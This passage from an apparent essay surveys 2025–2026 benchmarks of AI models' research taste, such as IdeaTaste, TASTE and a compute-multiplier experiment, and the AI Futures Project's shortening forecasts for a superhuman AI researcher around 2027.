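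The commenter found one clear jump among the records, in November 2024, when participants began using FlexAttention, a tool that speeds up one of the main calculations in a language model. Otherwise, speed improved fairly smoothly with the number of attempts. Progress seems to have come more from many small advances than from a few breakthroughs.

But one participant can set several records, so the number of records doesn't measure how many people set them. The contest also fixes the goal in advance, so nobody gets credit for deciding that a different kind of model is worth training, which is where an exceptional researcher might matter most.

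Many people may also contribute by producing better training data. A second commenter cites an estimate that companies spend billions of dollars on data produced by people, and an argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If that argument is right, some of the credit given to a few algorithm designers belongs to the many more people who write worked solutions and other examples for models to learn from.

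### Can AI models recognise good research?

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that most tests of a model's research judgement compare its choices with what people later published or cited. In TastyBench, an early example from December 2025, models had to predict which of 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models would gain citations fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly. But citations partly reflect reputation and fashion, and the models saw only short descriptions of the work, so a poor score doesn't prove that a model has poor research judgement.

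In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals with papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 percent as well as the papers matched one another, and the choice of literature 26 percent as well. The models often found the same problems as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Making the group of AI researchers up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap.

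The ideas of a brilliant researcher who started a new direction would also match few other papers. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing who wrote them. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. However, the models tested included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may understate what the strongest models can do.

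In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared models with people more directly. They had AI safety researchers score AI-written research proposals, then tested whether models could tell which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Most other models were close to chance. The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

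Before discussing the proposals, the ten researchers recruited by Baig and colleagues agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgements that they felt strongly about after discussion, and to 77 percent in the final test, which kept only pairs with a large difference in score. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience, so few of them were probably among the best in the field. Still, if experienced people disagree this much about which proposals are good, a laboratory may have trouble telling whose taste to copy.

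### Testing taste with real experiments

Running the experiments shows which research idea works better, so people don't have to agree on it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model reads two research ideas and predicts which will work better on a set of benchmarks. The test checks the predictions against experimental results, but people have already chosen the ideas it compares.

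Jaffe and Sherburn let models choose the experiments too. In eight tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist harmful prompts, the model under test plans experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a common AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for it.

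The score is a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

Three experts worked on each task on average. If they were typical of the researchers in the AI Futures Model, the best of three would have about 1.4 times the median's taste. Opus 5.5 would then have about 3.3 times, not far below the top researcher's 3.7. But there are several reasons not to conclude that it is nearly as good as the best human researcher:

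- The tasks fix the problem in advance, so they don't test whether a model can choose one worth solving.
- A compute multiplier can exaggerate a small difference. Suppose the expert improves quickly for 20 hours and then gains only 2 percent more in the next 20. A model that is 2 percent better at the 20-hour mark already has a multiplier of 2. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.
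- The models always knew how their work would be scored. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although the drop was not statistically significant.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in the 540 AI submissions they classified, or in the human ones. Most of the experts combined known methods, and only 8 percent of their submissions changed one substantially. Nobody in the test needed to invent anything, so it provides little evidence about the rare researcher who does.

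If taste for real AI research improves as quickly as it does on these tasks, forecasts change a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate of improvement into the August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model, using the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its builders. This raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 percent. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These results assume that models' ability to choose problems is improving just as fast, which the study didn't test.

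### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in the same direction. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI equal to the top human researcher was 2031. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that his median for an earlier milestone, automated coding, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly in August, when Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

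Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed development. They expected that by then a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

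Their main evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025, the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about test difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

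METR's explicit guess is that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80 percent of 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues say that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power for training couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. Most of the tests have clear goals and results that can be checked, so the scores may be weak evidence about taste in choosing problems.

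A speed-up of 1.7 times was a surprise, since even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given it a chance of less than 4 percent by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the simulations that reached it, and in these the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Adding an estimate that AI had sped up progress by 1.2 times in May made the date later. Simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in research taste or extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

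The February date deserves less weight than the simpler estimates. In the median case among the selected simulations, AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, so it would have to match the top researchers within five months. With the median values from December 2025, that improvement takes about a 200-fold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency). The selected simulations progress this quickly because they combine settings that the group had considered unlikely. When a model gives the observed result a less than 4 percent chance, the unlikely settings may be right, but the model's structure may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

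The group has also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. But by their reading of METR's estimates, the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of the scenario.
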